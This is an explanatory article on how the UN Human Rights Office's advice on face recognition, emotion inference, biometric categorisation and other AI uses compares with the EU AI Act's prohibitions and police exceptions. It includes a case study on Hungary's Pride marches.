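# The UN Human Rights Office and the EU AI Act: what it asked for and what the law provides

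## What is the UN Human Rights Office, and what was the EU negotiating?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a deal on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. During the negotiations, the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or the UN Human Rights Office) commented publicly on which uses of AI the law should forbid and how it should treat others that put people's rights at risk. Its main intervention was an open letter to the three EU institutions on 8 November 2023. OHCHR based its arguments on international human rights law, which is older than the Act and separate from it. It took no part in the lawmaking, and EU lawmakers were not bound to follow its advice.

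### The Office and its powers

OHCHR belongs to the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff that works under the Secretary-General. The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner on 20 December 1993 through its resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. OHCHR has its headquarters in Geneva. Since 2009 it has also had a regional office in Brussels, whose staff work on human rights gaps in EU legislation, according to *Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Regional Office for Europe*, a profile from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

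Two people led OHCHR while the EU was negotiating. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, held the post from September 2018 until 31 August 2022 (Panorama.am, *Volker Turk appointed new UN human rights chief*, 2022). Volker Türk, an Austrian diplomat and long-serving UN official, took over on 12 October 2022. OHCHR's main report on AI and privacy, of September 2021, dates from Bachelet's time, and the letter of November 2023 from Türk's. Türk is still in office. In July 2026 the General Assembly renewed his appointment until October 2030 by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions (United Nations, *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*). In the debate before the vote, Ireland, on behalf of the EU, argued for the full four years.

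Under the 1993 resolution, the High Commissioner may make recommendations to UN bodies, give advice and technical help to states that request it, and hold a dialogue with all governments. The High Commissioner must respect states' sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction. The resolution gives no power to amend, suspend or veto a law, and EU procedure gives OHCHR no vote. Türk's open letter (2023) fits this position in tone, offering an analysis, recommendations and the Office's support in finishing the text.

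Such advice carries some weight because it rests on a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds every EU member state, though the EU itself is not a party. OHCHR's interpretation of the Covenant is not binding, so EU lawmakers could reject its advice without breaking any rule. But the Covenant still binds the national police forces and ministries that would use many of the AI systems in question, and an EU regulation cannot release them from it.

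The independent experts who also speak under the UN's name are separate from OHCHR, though readers often confuse the two. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints these experts, including special rapporteurs, to report on a theme or a country. They are not UN staff and receive no salary for this work (UN News, *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation*, 2023). OHCHR does give them administrative and logistical support, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, and this is probably one reason for the confusion.

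On 2 June 2023, ahead of a digital rights conference in Costa Rica, a group of these experts warned about AI-based biometric surveillance, which recognises people by their faces or other bodily traits. They called for "urgent and strict regulatory red lines" on technologies that claim to recognise emotion or gender. The website of an international federation of arts councils reprinted the statement, *New and emerging technologies need urgent oversight and robust transparency* (2023), with OHCHR's name in the byline. But the experts were speaking for themselves, so their demands are not evidence of what the Office wanted from the EU.

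### The test for interference with privacy

Article 17 of the Covenant protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with their privacy. Those two adjectives carry a good deal of law. The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant (and a different body from the Human Rights Council), has spelled them out in general comments and in decisions on individual complaints. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the September 2021 report, draws on that work and applies the result to AI. An interference is permissible only if it meets all of these conditions:

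1. **Basis in law.** A law must allow the interference and must specify in detail the precise circumstances in which the authorities may carry it out.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The interference must serve a purpose that the Covenant allows.
3. **Necessity.** The measure must be capable of achieving the aim, and no less intrusive measure may be available that would achieve it equally well.
4. **Proportionality.** The importance of the aim must justify the harm, including the harm that the measure does in combination with others already in place.
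5. **Essence.** The interference must leave the core of the right intact.

The state is responsible for working through these questions before it acts. OHCHR advises governments considering a new surveillance tool to first review the tools they already have.

Suppose a city's police are looking for a murder suspect. They mount a camera over a square and run live face recognition on everyone who crosses it. The software turns each face into a digital template, compares it with the suspect's, and returns a probability that the two belong to the same person.

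A general statutory duty to prevent crime would not be enough of a legal basis. The law would have to state when police may scan a crowd, for instance for which offences and for how long. Catching a murder suspect is clearly a legitimate aim, but necessity is harder to show. The police need some reason to think the suspect will come to this square, since otherwise the camera cannot help find him. If officers with a photograph outside his flat would be as likely to find him, the police must do that instead.

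Most of the argument is about proportionality. If 20,000 people crossed the square in a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand (both numbers are invented to show the scale), the police would have 20 false alerts in their search for one man, who may never turn up. OHCHR warns that such errors can affect some groups more than others, and that people are less free to speak, gather and move about when they know the authorities can identify and track them in public. The argument for using the software is the gravity of a murder. The same use would surely be disproportionate if the suspect were a shoplifter.

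The last condition concerns how far the practice extends. One afternoon's search leaves people's privacy in public largely intact, but a permanent network over every square in the country would arguably destroy it. On these facts, one could argue for a short search for a murder suspect under a precise law, but not for the permanent network.

The police could argue that if the software discards non-matching faces within a fraction of a second, only the suspect suffers any real interference. OHCHR's report suggests an answer, because much of the harm it describes comes from people losing the ability to go about their lives unobserved, which quick deletion does not restore. If scanning the passers-by also counts as interference, the police must justify 20,000 interferences before they begin, rather than one.

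The test can also rule out a measure altogether. OHCHR's examples are laws that make telecoms companies retain everyone's communications data, and compulsory biometric identification for welfare recipients who have no alternative. It therefore concludes that states should prohibit AI applications that cannot pass the test and regulate others more strictly the greater the risk to human rights.

The Covenant also obliges states to protect people from interference by private parties, including companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, states must protect people from abuses that involve companies, companies must avoid infringing rights and deal with harm in which they are involved, and victims must have access to a remedy. The Principles are not a treaty. Their main tool is human rights due diligence,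 a continuing process of identifying, preventing and mitigating harm. OHCHR's report points out that states can make due diligence compulsory by law.

### How the AI Act works

Most regulators that had turned to AI by then had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU chose binding rules, in a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, divides AI systems into four levels of risk:

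| Level | Legal consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibition, in some cases with exceptions | Social scoring |
| High risk | Permission subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight | Software that sorts job applications |
| Limited risk | Transparency duties | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal or no risk | No new duties | A spam filter |

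Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models on which developers build many different products.

A system's risk level depends mostly on what people use it for, and less on the technique inside it. For example, the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, and treats it as high-risk in most other settings. Much of the negotiation was therefore about the wording of particular uses, and changing a few words could move a product to a different row of the table.

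Duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges (definition quoted in Pavlidis, 2026, *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*). A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example of the square, the company that sells the face-matching software is the provider and the police force is the deployer. A force that built its own software and put it into service under its own name would be both. The Act also covers firms outside the EU when people in the EU use what their systems produce.

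*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity". Lawmakers applied that idea in advance to whole categories of use, whereas article 17 requires a state to justify each interference on its own facts. A welfare office could buy a system whose provider had met every duty for high-risk products and still violate the Covenant by using it, because the system drew on far more personal data than the decision required.

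The two bodies of law overlap, however, so OHCHR made its arguments in terms that EU lawyers already used. Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights work as legal thresholds throughout the Act. Those rights come from the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which the EU's Court of Justice also applies tests of necessity and proportionality. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment, the court used those tests against the mass retention of communications data. Pavlidis cites the judgment to explain the Act's limits on face recognition, and OHCHR cites it in the 2021 report as authority for its own view of proportionality.

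### From proposal to law

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. It becomes law only if the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approve the same version. Parliament and the Council each settle their own position first. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in sessions called trilogues, to work out a compromise.

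The Commission presented its draft on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023), and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). The first trilogue took place the same day. Further rounds followed on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October, and the last began on 6 December (European Parliament, 2024). Negotiators reached a political deal shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks (as counted by Agence Europe, a Brussels news service).

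Türk's letter arrived two weeks after the October trilogues and four weeks before the last one. By then the Parliament and the Council had fixed their opening positions, and there was little room for new ideas from outside. Türk presented the Office's analysis as a response to proposals that had emerged during the debate, and in much of the annex the Office supports or expresses concern about particular proposals.

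After the deal, the Parliament formally approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Radel-Cormann's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Council approved it on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. The original prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and most other provisions were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added a prohibition on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other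 products, according to the Council of the EU's timeline.

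## What did the Office say between 2021 and 2023, and who took it up?

OHCHR asked for a pause in the use of face recognition before any draft of the AI Act existed. In June 2020 OHCHR (2020) reported to the Human Rights Council on new technologies and peaceful protest, and Bachelet called for a moratorium on face recognition at demonstrations. The moratorium was to last until states met conditions such as transparency, oversight and human rights due diligence, according to UN News' *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*. Over the next two years the Office extended the request to all public spaces and described what use it might accept afterwards. Its 2023 letter to the EU no longer used the word "moratorium".

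### The 2021 report

The privacy report of September 2021 came out almost five months after the Commission's draft. OHCHR addressed its recommendations to all states and mentioned the EU proposal only in footnotes.

In paragraph 59(c), OHCHR asked states to "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also asked for moratoriums on the sale and use of systems that carry a high risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards are in place.

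In paragraph 45, OHCHR gave two examples of AI uses that states should ban: social scoring by governments, meaning official ratings of people's general conduct, and systems that sort people into groups on grounds such as race or sex, where this amounts to prohibited discrimination. Its example for a moratorium was live face recognition at a distance. Elsewhere in the report, it criticised emotion recognition, which it said "lacks a solid scientific basis", and argued that a computer's prediction should never by itself give the police reasonable suspicion against someone. But it did not name either emotion recognition or crime prediction as something to ban.

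Paragraph 59(d) contains the full request on biometrics, and it is broader than the example in paragraph 45. OHCHR asked for a moratorium on "remote biometric recognition technologies in public spaces". As the Office used the term, biometric recognition can work from a person's voice or gait as well as the face, and the recommendation made no distinction between live and recorded footage. The moratorium should last at least until the responsible authorities can demonstrate:

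- compliance with privacy and data protection standards;
- the absence of significant accuracy problems;
- the absence of discriminatory impacts.

States would also have to carry out recommendations from the 2020 protest report, including due diligence throughout a system's life.

Paragraph 59(d) puts the burden of proof on the authorities. A police force that wanted to scan a city square could measure its system's error rates and check whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. Compliance with privacy standards is harder to demonstrate, because a more accurate system is also better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong. The moratorium might therefore never end for some uses. In paragraph 45, OHCHR wanted the pause to continue until states had ensured that the technology "cannot violate human rights". If that standard is read literally, hardly any police tool could meet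 it. The Office did not explain how the two conditions fit together, and paragraph 45 offers more support for a permanent ban than paragraph 59(d) does.

OHCHR's three references to the Commission's proposal are favourable or neutral. It welcomed "recent efforts to limit or ban" real-time biometric recognition, citing the draft's article 5(1)(d) in a footnote as an example. That article restricted police use of live identification in public spaces, with exceptions. According to *UN rights chief*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, earlier drafts of the Act allowed such use only in searches for missing persons, terrorists and suspects in major crimes. OHCHR itself asked for a moratorium, which went further because it would allow no exceptions while it lasted and also covered recorded footage. The Commission's restriction, however, was meant to be permanent.

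The other two footnotes refer to the draft's risk-based approach and its register of high-risk systems. Both features matched OHCHR's advice to states, which included public registers of AI tools that are critical for human rights. The EU had also sent a submission for the report, and OHCHR cited that submission to support the welcome for limits on live recognition and the ban on social scoring. So at this stage the Office was drawing on the EU's ideas as well as offering its own.

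### What might follow a moratorium

OHCHR returned to the subject in August 2022, in a privacy report on hacking tools, encryption and the surveillance of public spaces. The report again mentions the AI Act only in a footnote, which cites it alongside a Washington State law and guidelines from the European Data Protection Board as a sign that lawmakers had begun to regulate biometric surveillance. In the same passage, OHCHR complained that most authorities were still running such systems without a legal basis.

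The Office repeated its call for a moratorium and now also described the use it could accept once the safeguards were in place. "If used at all", the technology should be reserved for serious crime and serious threats to public safety. Its use would require authorisation by an independent body and regular independent audits of its effect on human rights, and the authorities would have to rule out discriminatory effects. Any surveillance of public spaces should be limited to specific places and times. The conditions from 2020 and 2021 continued to apply.

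This moved OHCHR closer to the Commission than to the campaign groups in at least one respect. Both OHCHR and the Commission could accept live face recognition in a short list of serious cases. The Commission's draft let police use these exceptions as soon as the law applied, but OHCHR wanted the authorities to prove their safeguards first.

In its 2022 report, OHCHR also responded more directly to the argument that quick deletion protects passers-by. Face recognition in a public space requires collecting and processing every face the camera captures, which OHCHR treated as interference with privacy on a "mass and indiscriminate scale". It added that searching recorded footage can be just as intrusive as live identification, unless the authorities use it with the "utmost restraint".

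OHCHR cited research on whether surveillance with ordinary video cameras works. Most studies found at best modest reductions in some offences, such as vehicle crime, and generally no effect on violent crime. OHCHR also cited a widely used gunshot detection system that had wrongly identified other sounds as shots in 89 per cent of cases. These findings are a good reason to ask police for evidence before they buy new equipment. They are less relevant to face recognition itself, since a camera that fails to deter violence might still help to find a known suspect.

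### Türk's speech of July 2023

Türk spoke about AI regulation at a side event at the Human Rights Council on 12 July 2023, four weeks after the Parliament adopted its position on the Act. He opened with the question of "what the limits should be on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies". The speech did not mention the Act by name, but much of it applied to the negotiations.

Türk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights*, contrasted two ways of regulating AI. One relies on risk alone and leaves developers largely to regulate and assess themselves, which in Türk's view puts too much weight on the private sector and leaves large gaps. The other, which Türk preferred, builds human rights into every stage, from selecting data to using the finished product. Türk wanted laws to require human rights assessments before, during and after a system's use. Citing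 social media as a warning, Türk said governments should not let the industry "assert that self-regulation is sufficient", in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *UN High Commissioner says facial recognition could lead to destruction of privacy*.

In 2021 the Office had spoken well of risk-based regulation and named the AI Act as an example. The speech is easier to read as an objection to companies deciding how risky their own products are than as a reversal, because the Office still wanted the strictest rules for the greatest risks. Four months later it made the same objection to a specific proposal in the AI Act negotiations.

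Türk also repeated the principle in paragraph 59(c) that states should ban or suspend technologies that cannot comply with human rights law. Türk used stronger language about face recognition than the Office's reports had, saying it could lead to mass surveillance of public spaces, "destroying any concept of privacy", but proposed no specific rule for it.

Campaigners responded quickly. *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023), from the digital rights alliance AUDRi, repeated the speech nearly point by point. Its signatories included Amnesty International and the World Wide Web Foundation. They said Türk had called for a global agreement on AI regulation under UN leadership, but in the speech he had only suggested exploring an international advisory body for particularly risky technologies. They also focused on a different negotiation, urging governments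 to act through the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement then in preparation.

### The letter of November 2023

The letter reached the EU institutions while they were negotiating compromises. On the covering page of *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*, Türk (2023) commended the EU's ambition and predicted that the Act would influence rules elsewhere in the world. The annex is blunter and covers the classification of high-risk systems, biometric surveillance and crime prediction, fundamental rights impact assessments, technical standards, and exemptions for national security, law enforcement and border control.

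The letter went to all three institutions, but OHCHR sided with the Parliament. It welcomed the Parliament's position on biometric surveillance and strongly supported the Parliament's proposal on impact assessments. It noted with concern a "blanket exemption" for national security, which it attributed to the Council.

By then, negotiators and outside groups had several positions on remote biometric identification to choose from. The differences are easiest to see in the earlier example of the live search for a murder suspect in a city square.

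| Position | Could the police run the search? |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Yes, under the exception for suspects in major crimes |
| OHCHR, September 2021 | No, until the authorities had met the conditions for lifting the moratorium |
| OHCHR, August 2022 | No, until then; afterwards yes, at a specific place and time and with independent authorisation |
| Parliament, June 2023 | No |
| Civil society groups, July 2023 | No, and they could not search recorded footage later either |
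| Türk's letter, November 2023 | Unclear |

Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), published on the day of Türk's speech, sets out the civil society position. It demands a full ban on live and retrospective identification in publicly accessible spaces, "by all actors, without exception". The Parliament's text was less strict. Biometric Update reported that month that it banned all real-time biometric surveillance but placed only "significant limitations" on retrospective use.

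The annex leaves Türk's position unclear. It says OHCHR "strongly supports efforts at strictly limiting, or prohibiting as appropriate," highly intrusive surveillance, but not when prohibition would be appropriate. The next sentence, on the proportionality of remote biometric surveillance, is copied word for word from the 2022 report. In that report the Office continued, "Against this background", by welcoming efforts to limit or ban the technology and recalling its call for a moratorium. In 2023, after a new example about police scanning crowds or protests, the same three words introduce a welcome for "the Parliament's strong position in this matter". The drafters evidently worked from the older text and replaced the call for a moratorium with support for the Parliament. They probably did so because the trilogue dispute was between a ban and a list of exceptions, and a third option would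 have helped nobody at that stage.

OHCHR probably wanted to support the Parliament without giving up its own 2022 view that narrow uses of remote identification might one day be lawful. It welcomed the position of the Parliament, the only institution that wanted to ban live identification, and called police scanning of crowds or protests "indiscriminate" and an unacceptable risk to human rights. That could be read as endorsing a ban. But in the same paragraph OHCHR supported outright bans on four other practices, and it used a looser phrase for remote identification. The four were sorting people by protected characteristics from their biometric data, inferring their emotions, predicting crime by individuals, and scraping images indiscriminately to build face recognition databases. Even if OHCHR was endorsing the Parliament's ban, it did not ask for what the civil society groups wanted, since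 the Parliament's text left room for some retrospective searches.

The Office had become stricter on other practices. It now listed emotion recognition and crime prediction, which it had only criticised in 2021, among the practices to ban. It also listed untargeted scraping, after the 2022 report had described the photo collection of the company Clearview AI as "a massive intrusion of privacy rights".

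### Reception

The trade press covered the letter immediately. Biometric Update quoted it at length and relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that the Parliament was considering allowing limited real-time use of face recognition in return for concessions elsewhere. If the report was right, Türk was praising the Parliament's strong position in the same week that it was considering giving up part of it. FindBiometrics' *UN’s Human Rights Commissioner Weights in on AI Act* (2023) found a "nuanced view of biometric technology" and mentioned UN support for biometrics in humanitarian aid, a subject Türk's letter does not mention.

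Campaign groups made more use of Türk's letter. On 29 November, a week before the last trilogue, more than a dozen organisations wrote to the Council's members. Their letter, Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), names the UN human rights office among the institutions that wanted more regulation and oversight of AI in policing, migration and national security, "not less". This is a fair account of the annex, which uses almost the same phrase, and Amnesty International's copy of the groups' letter (2023) links to Türk's in its references. In the paragraph after they mention the UN office, the signatories demand a full ban on remote biometric identification. They speak only for themselves there, though a hurried reader could easily attribute the demand to the UN as well.

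A second coalition letter followed on 8 December, during the final trilogue. In the *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the signatories told negotiators that the High Commissioner, the EU's data protection authorities and others backed the Parliament's position on prohibitions. This too was broadly accurate, although on live identification the High Commissioner's word was "welcomes", which is weaker than "backs".

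### Did the negotiators respond?

The evidence that the letter changed anyone's mind in the trilogues is circumstantial at best. Most of what OHCHR supported was already in the position the Parliament had adopted five months earlier. Where the final Act matches the letter, the Parliament's own bargaining is usually enough to explain the match.

Other groups were pressing the same points. On 23 October, the day before a trilogue, NGOs wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the Parliament's lead negotiators, urging them to hold on to its fundamental rights protections (Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023)). Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, issued a joint statement on the trilogue that shared OHCHR's objection to companies classifying their own systems.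 They pointed out that the Parliament's Legal Service also objected.

The Parliament was reportedly moving away from the position on live face recognition that Türk had welcomed, and the final Act lets police use the technology in some cases. The letter may have limited that retreat, but nobody could tell from the text of the Act whether it did.

Better evidence would be a negotiator's own account, or a provision that traces back to a request only OHCHR had made. The annex may contain one such request. OHCHR recommended that the EU give material support to under-resourced groups so that they could take part in writing technical standards, and it did so without referring to any institution's proposal.

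## How far do the Act's prohibitions meet the Office's requests?

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act cover all five practices that OHCHR singled out in its November 2023 letter. Only the ban on the untargeted scraping of facial images is about as broad as the Office wanted. In the other four cases the negotiators narrowed the ban or gave the police exceptions.

The bans come mainly from the Parliament, which in June 2023 proposed prohibiting all five practices. The Commission's 2021 draft restricted live biometric identification by the police but did not prohibit any of the other four practices, and neither did the Council's position of December 2022. A breach can now cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent online guide to the Act.

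*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest source on what the terms mean. The European Commission published it two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators and companies will usually start from them.

### Remote biometric identification

OHCHR had asked for strict limits on remote biometric identification, or prohibition "as appropriate", because this intrusive practice affects large numbers of people. It had also welcomed the Parliament's ban on live identification in public places. The Council wanted exceptions for the police, and the December 2023 deal included them. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* notes that this departed from the Parliament's position.

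Under article 5(1)(h), the police and anyone acting for them may not use live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
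3. finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence that appears in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II has sixteen entries. They include murder, rape and terrorism, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Burglary and shoplifting are not on the list.

In the earlier example of the murder suspect in a city square, the police could now run the search, but only if their country has passed a law allowing this use, because article 5 itself does not authorise it. They must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They also need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, who must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and target are limited to what is necessary. Each authorisation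 covers a single use, so the police cannot get one approval for a permanent camera and then use face matching whenever they like.

In an emergency, the police may start using the software before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. Even with authorisation, they may not arrest anyone solely because the software reports a match.

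The police also need a reason to expect the person they are looking for at the place they scan. The European Commission gives the example of a city festival where officers film people at the entrances and compare their faces with a watchlist. They may not do this just in the hope of catching wanted criminals, but they may if they have a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant and reason to believe he will attend. The Act limits the reasons for a scan, but a lawful scan still captures the faces of everyone who passes, which OHCHR described in 2022 as interference on a mass scale.

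Still, the rule is close to the kind of use that OHCHR said in 2022 it might accept after a moratorium, which was limited to serious crimes and to specific places and times, and required independent authorisation. The Office had also wanted regular independent audits, but Article 5 relies instead on an assessment by the police themselves, notice of each use to two regulators, and annual reports.

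The ban in article 5 does not stop companies from selling live identification systems. It also does not stop a shopping mall from scanning its customers for shoplifters, unless the mall does so on behalf of the police. Data protection law may prohibit such scanning, and the Dutch data protection authority has warned a supermarket on that ground. The police may also install cameras capable of face recognition near places of worship or bars popular with LGBT+ people, because article 5 applies only once they use the face recognition. If people behave differently when they know the authorities could identify them, as OHCHR argued in 2021, some of the harm begins when the cameras are installed.

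#### Recorded footage

Article 5 does not prohibit the police from searching recorded footage. The Parliament had wanted to allow such searches only with a judge's prior authorisation and only for a specific serious crime. According to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, the deal still included the limit to serious crimes, but the final text of article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, does not.

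| | Live identification (article 5) | Recorded footage (article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Offences for which police may look for a suspect | Annex II offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises the search | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| Latest time to ask | Before the search, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Within 48 hours, emergency or not |
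| Searches that need no authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts linked to the offence |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, after the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules |

The exemption for first identification is large. Under the Act, police need no authorisation to identify an unknown person from footage of them committing an offence, which is probably one of the most common reasons for searching footage. But Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, the threat of one or a missing person. Member states may also pass stricter laws.

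#### The argument over police exceptions

The governments justify the exceptions in the Act's explanatory recitals by arguing that, in a few narrowly defined situations, a substantial public interest outweighs the risk to rights. The Commission's examples make this argument persuasive. If a kidnapper is moving a child by car, police could search for the child's face within a set area for a set time. After an attack that killed twelve people at a Christmas market, they could track the attacker through the nearest station and the stations where the next trains arrive.

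In a December 2023 letter that EDRi published, rights groups described the exceptions as a way to "legalise dangerous and discriminatory police AI". They blamed pressure from governments and security industry lobbyists. The coalition that wrote to the Council in late November argued that AI in policing, migration and national security worsens an already profound imbalance of power between the state and the people it watches (ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) reproduces the letter). Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional debate, later called the exceptions vague and the safeguards insufficient.

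The kidnapping case is hard for the rights groups to answer, but it does not justify the length of Annex II. The list includes drug trafficking, and the police in any large city could probably name a trafficking suspect to look for on most weekends. The complaint about vagueness is strongest for "foreseeable" terrorist attacks. The Commission borrows the Court of Justice's test of "sufficiently concrete circumstances", but judges will have to decide case by case what is concrete enough.

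The Act partly meets OHCHR's request on remote identification. It strictly limits live use by police but does not impose the ban that the Office had welcomed, and its rules for recorded footage are much more lenient.

### Face recognition at Hungary's Pride marches

In March 2025, about six weeks after the prohibitions took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and to use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, punishable by a fine.

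Live identification of the marchers would breach article 5. Attending a banned march is not in Annex II, a national law cannot add to that list, and searching for the marchers serves neither of the other two purposes. Hungary could reply that a petty offence is not a criminal offence, so the search is not "law enforcement" as the Act defines it. This defence is weak because the definition also includes protection against threats to public security, and the Court of Justice does not treat a country's own label for an offence as conclusive.

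Whether article 5 applies depends largely on when the police compare the faces. The European Commission regards identification as no longer live once the person has probably left the place. If officers photographed marchers and matched the pictures while the crowd was still in the street, that would arguably count as live use, but article 5 would not apply if they matched the faces the next day.

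In a very similar example in the Commission's guidelines, police search street and metro camera footage for a protest organiser who failed to notify the authorities, an offence that carries up to six months in prison. The Commission concludes that the Act does not prohibit this, but adds in a footnote that the strict necessity of the search is "questionable". It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition against a demonstrator disproportionate because there was no risk to public order or transport safety.

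Human rights law therefore provides a stronger legal objection than the Act to identifying marchers in Budapest the next day. Article 26(10) would add little even after 2027, since the police could argue that naming an unknown marcher is a first identification and needs no authorisation.

OHCHR had objected to this kind of surveillance well before Hungary passed its law. Next-day matching at Pride is hardly better than live scanning by the standards of Türk's letter on the scanning of protests and the Office's 2022 warning about recorded footage.

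When the Budapest march went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban, the AI Act's fines did not yet apply. A marcher whom the police had identified unlawfully would have had to go to a national court.

Hungary has since changed its government, and on 13 October 2026 its parliament voted to repeal the anti-LGBTQ provisions of a 2021 child protection law, which the authorities had used as grounds for banning Pride parades (NRK's *Ungarn opphever anti-LHBTQ-lover* (2026)). AFP called the vote the first significant step towards lifting the restrictions under the new prime minister, Péter Magyar (Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026)). Human rights advocates praised it but still saw decisive gaps (Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026)). Repealing these provisions does not by itself remove the police's power to use face recognition against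 petty offenders, and if that power remains, a later government could use it against a different march.

### Biometric categorisation

OHCHR supported a ban on systems that use biometric data to sort people by "the color of their skin, gender, or other protected characteristics". It argued, as it did for the bans on emotion inference, crime prediction and scraping, that these tools are deeply intrusive, threaten due process and have dangerous accuracy problems, often because they lack a scientific basis. The Parliament's ban also named gender. The Council proposed no ban.

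Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that sort individuals by what their biometric data supposedly reveals about their race, their religious or philosophical beliefs, their politics, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. This list is closed and omits gender and skin colour, the two characteristics that OHCHR named, so the ban covers neither. According to the European Commission, a system that claims to deduce race from a person's voice is prohibited, but one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not.

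Doctors may need to sort patients' images by skin colour to diagnose cancer, and developers may need to label faces by group to check that a training set represents everyone, so the Act exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets for such purposes. But the drafters could have kept these exemptions and still banned the sorting of people by gender in a shop or at a police checkpoint. On the Commission's reading, gender sorting may even escape the high-risk tier, because for biometric categorisation that tier covers characteristics that receive special protection under EU data protection law, and gender is not one of them.

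The Act partly meets the request. Its ban covers some of the worst uses, such as guessing from a photograph whether someone is gay or from a face whether someone is religious.

### Emotion inference

The Office wanted a ban on AI systems that seek to infer people's emotions, and set no limit on where it should apply. The Parliament proposed banning them in workplaces, education, policing and border management. The Council again proposed no ban. Article 5(1)(f) bans them only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons.

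The Commission reads the ban broadly within those two settings. It counts job interviews as part of the workplace, and an employer may not use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. But the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing patterns. It does not cover software that judges the mood of a written text, or software that detects a driver's fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion.

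Outside work and education, the Act generally classifies emotion inference as high-risk. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. A bank may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, and the police may screen a football crowd for aggression.

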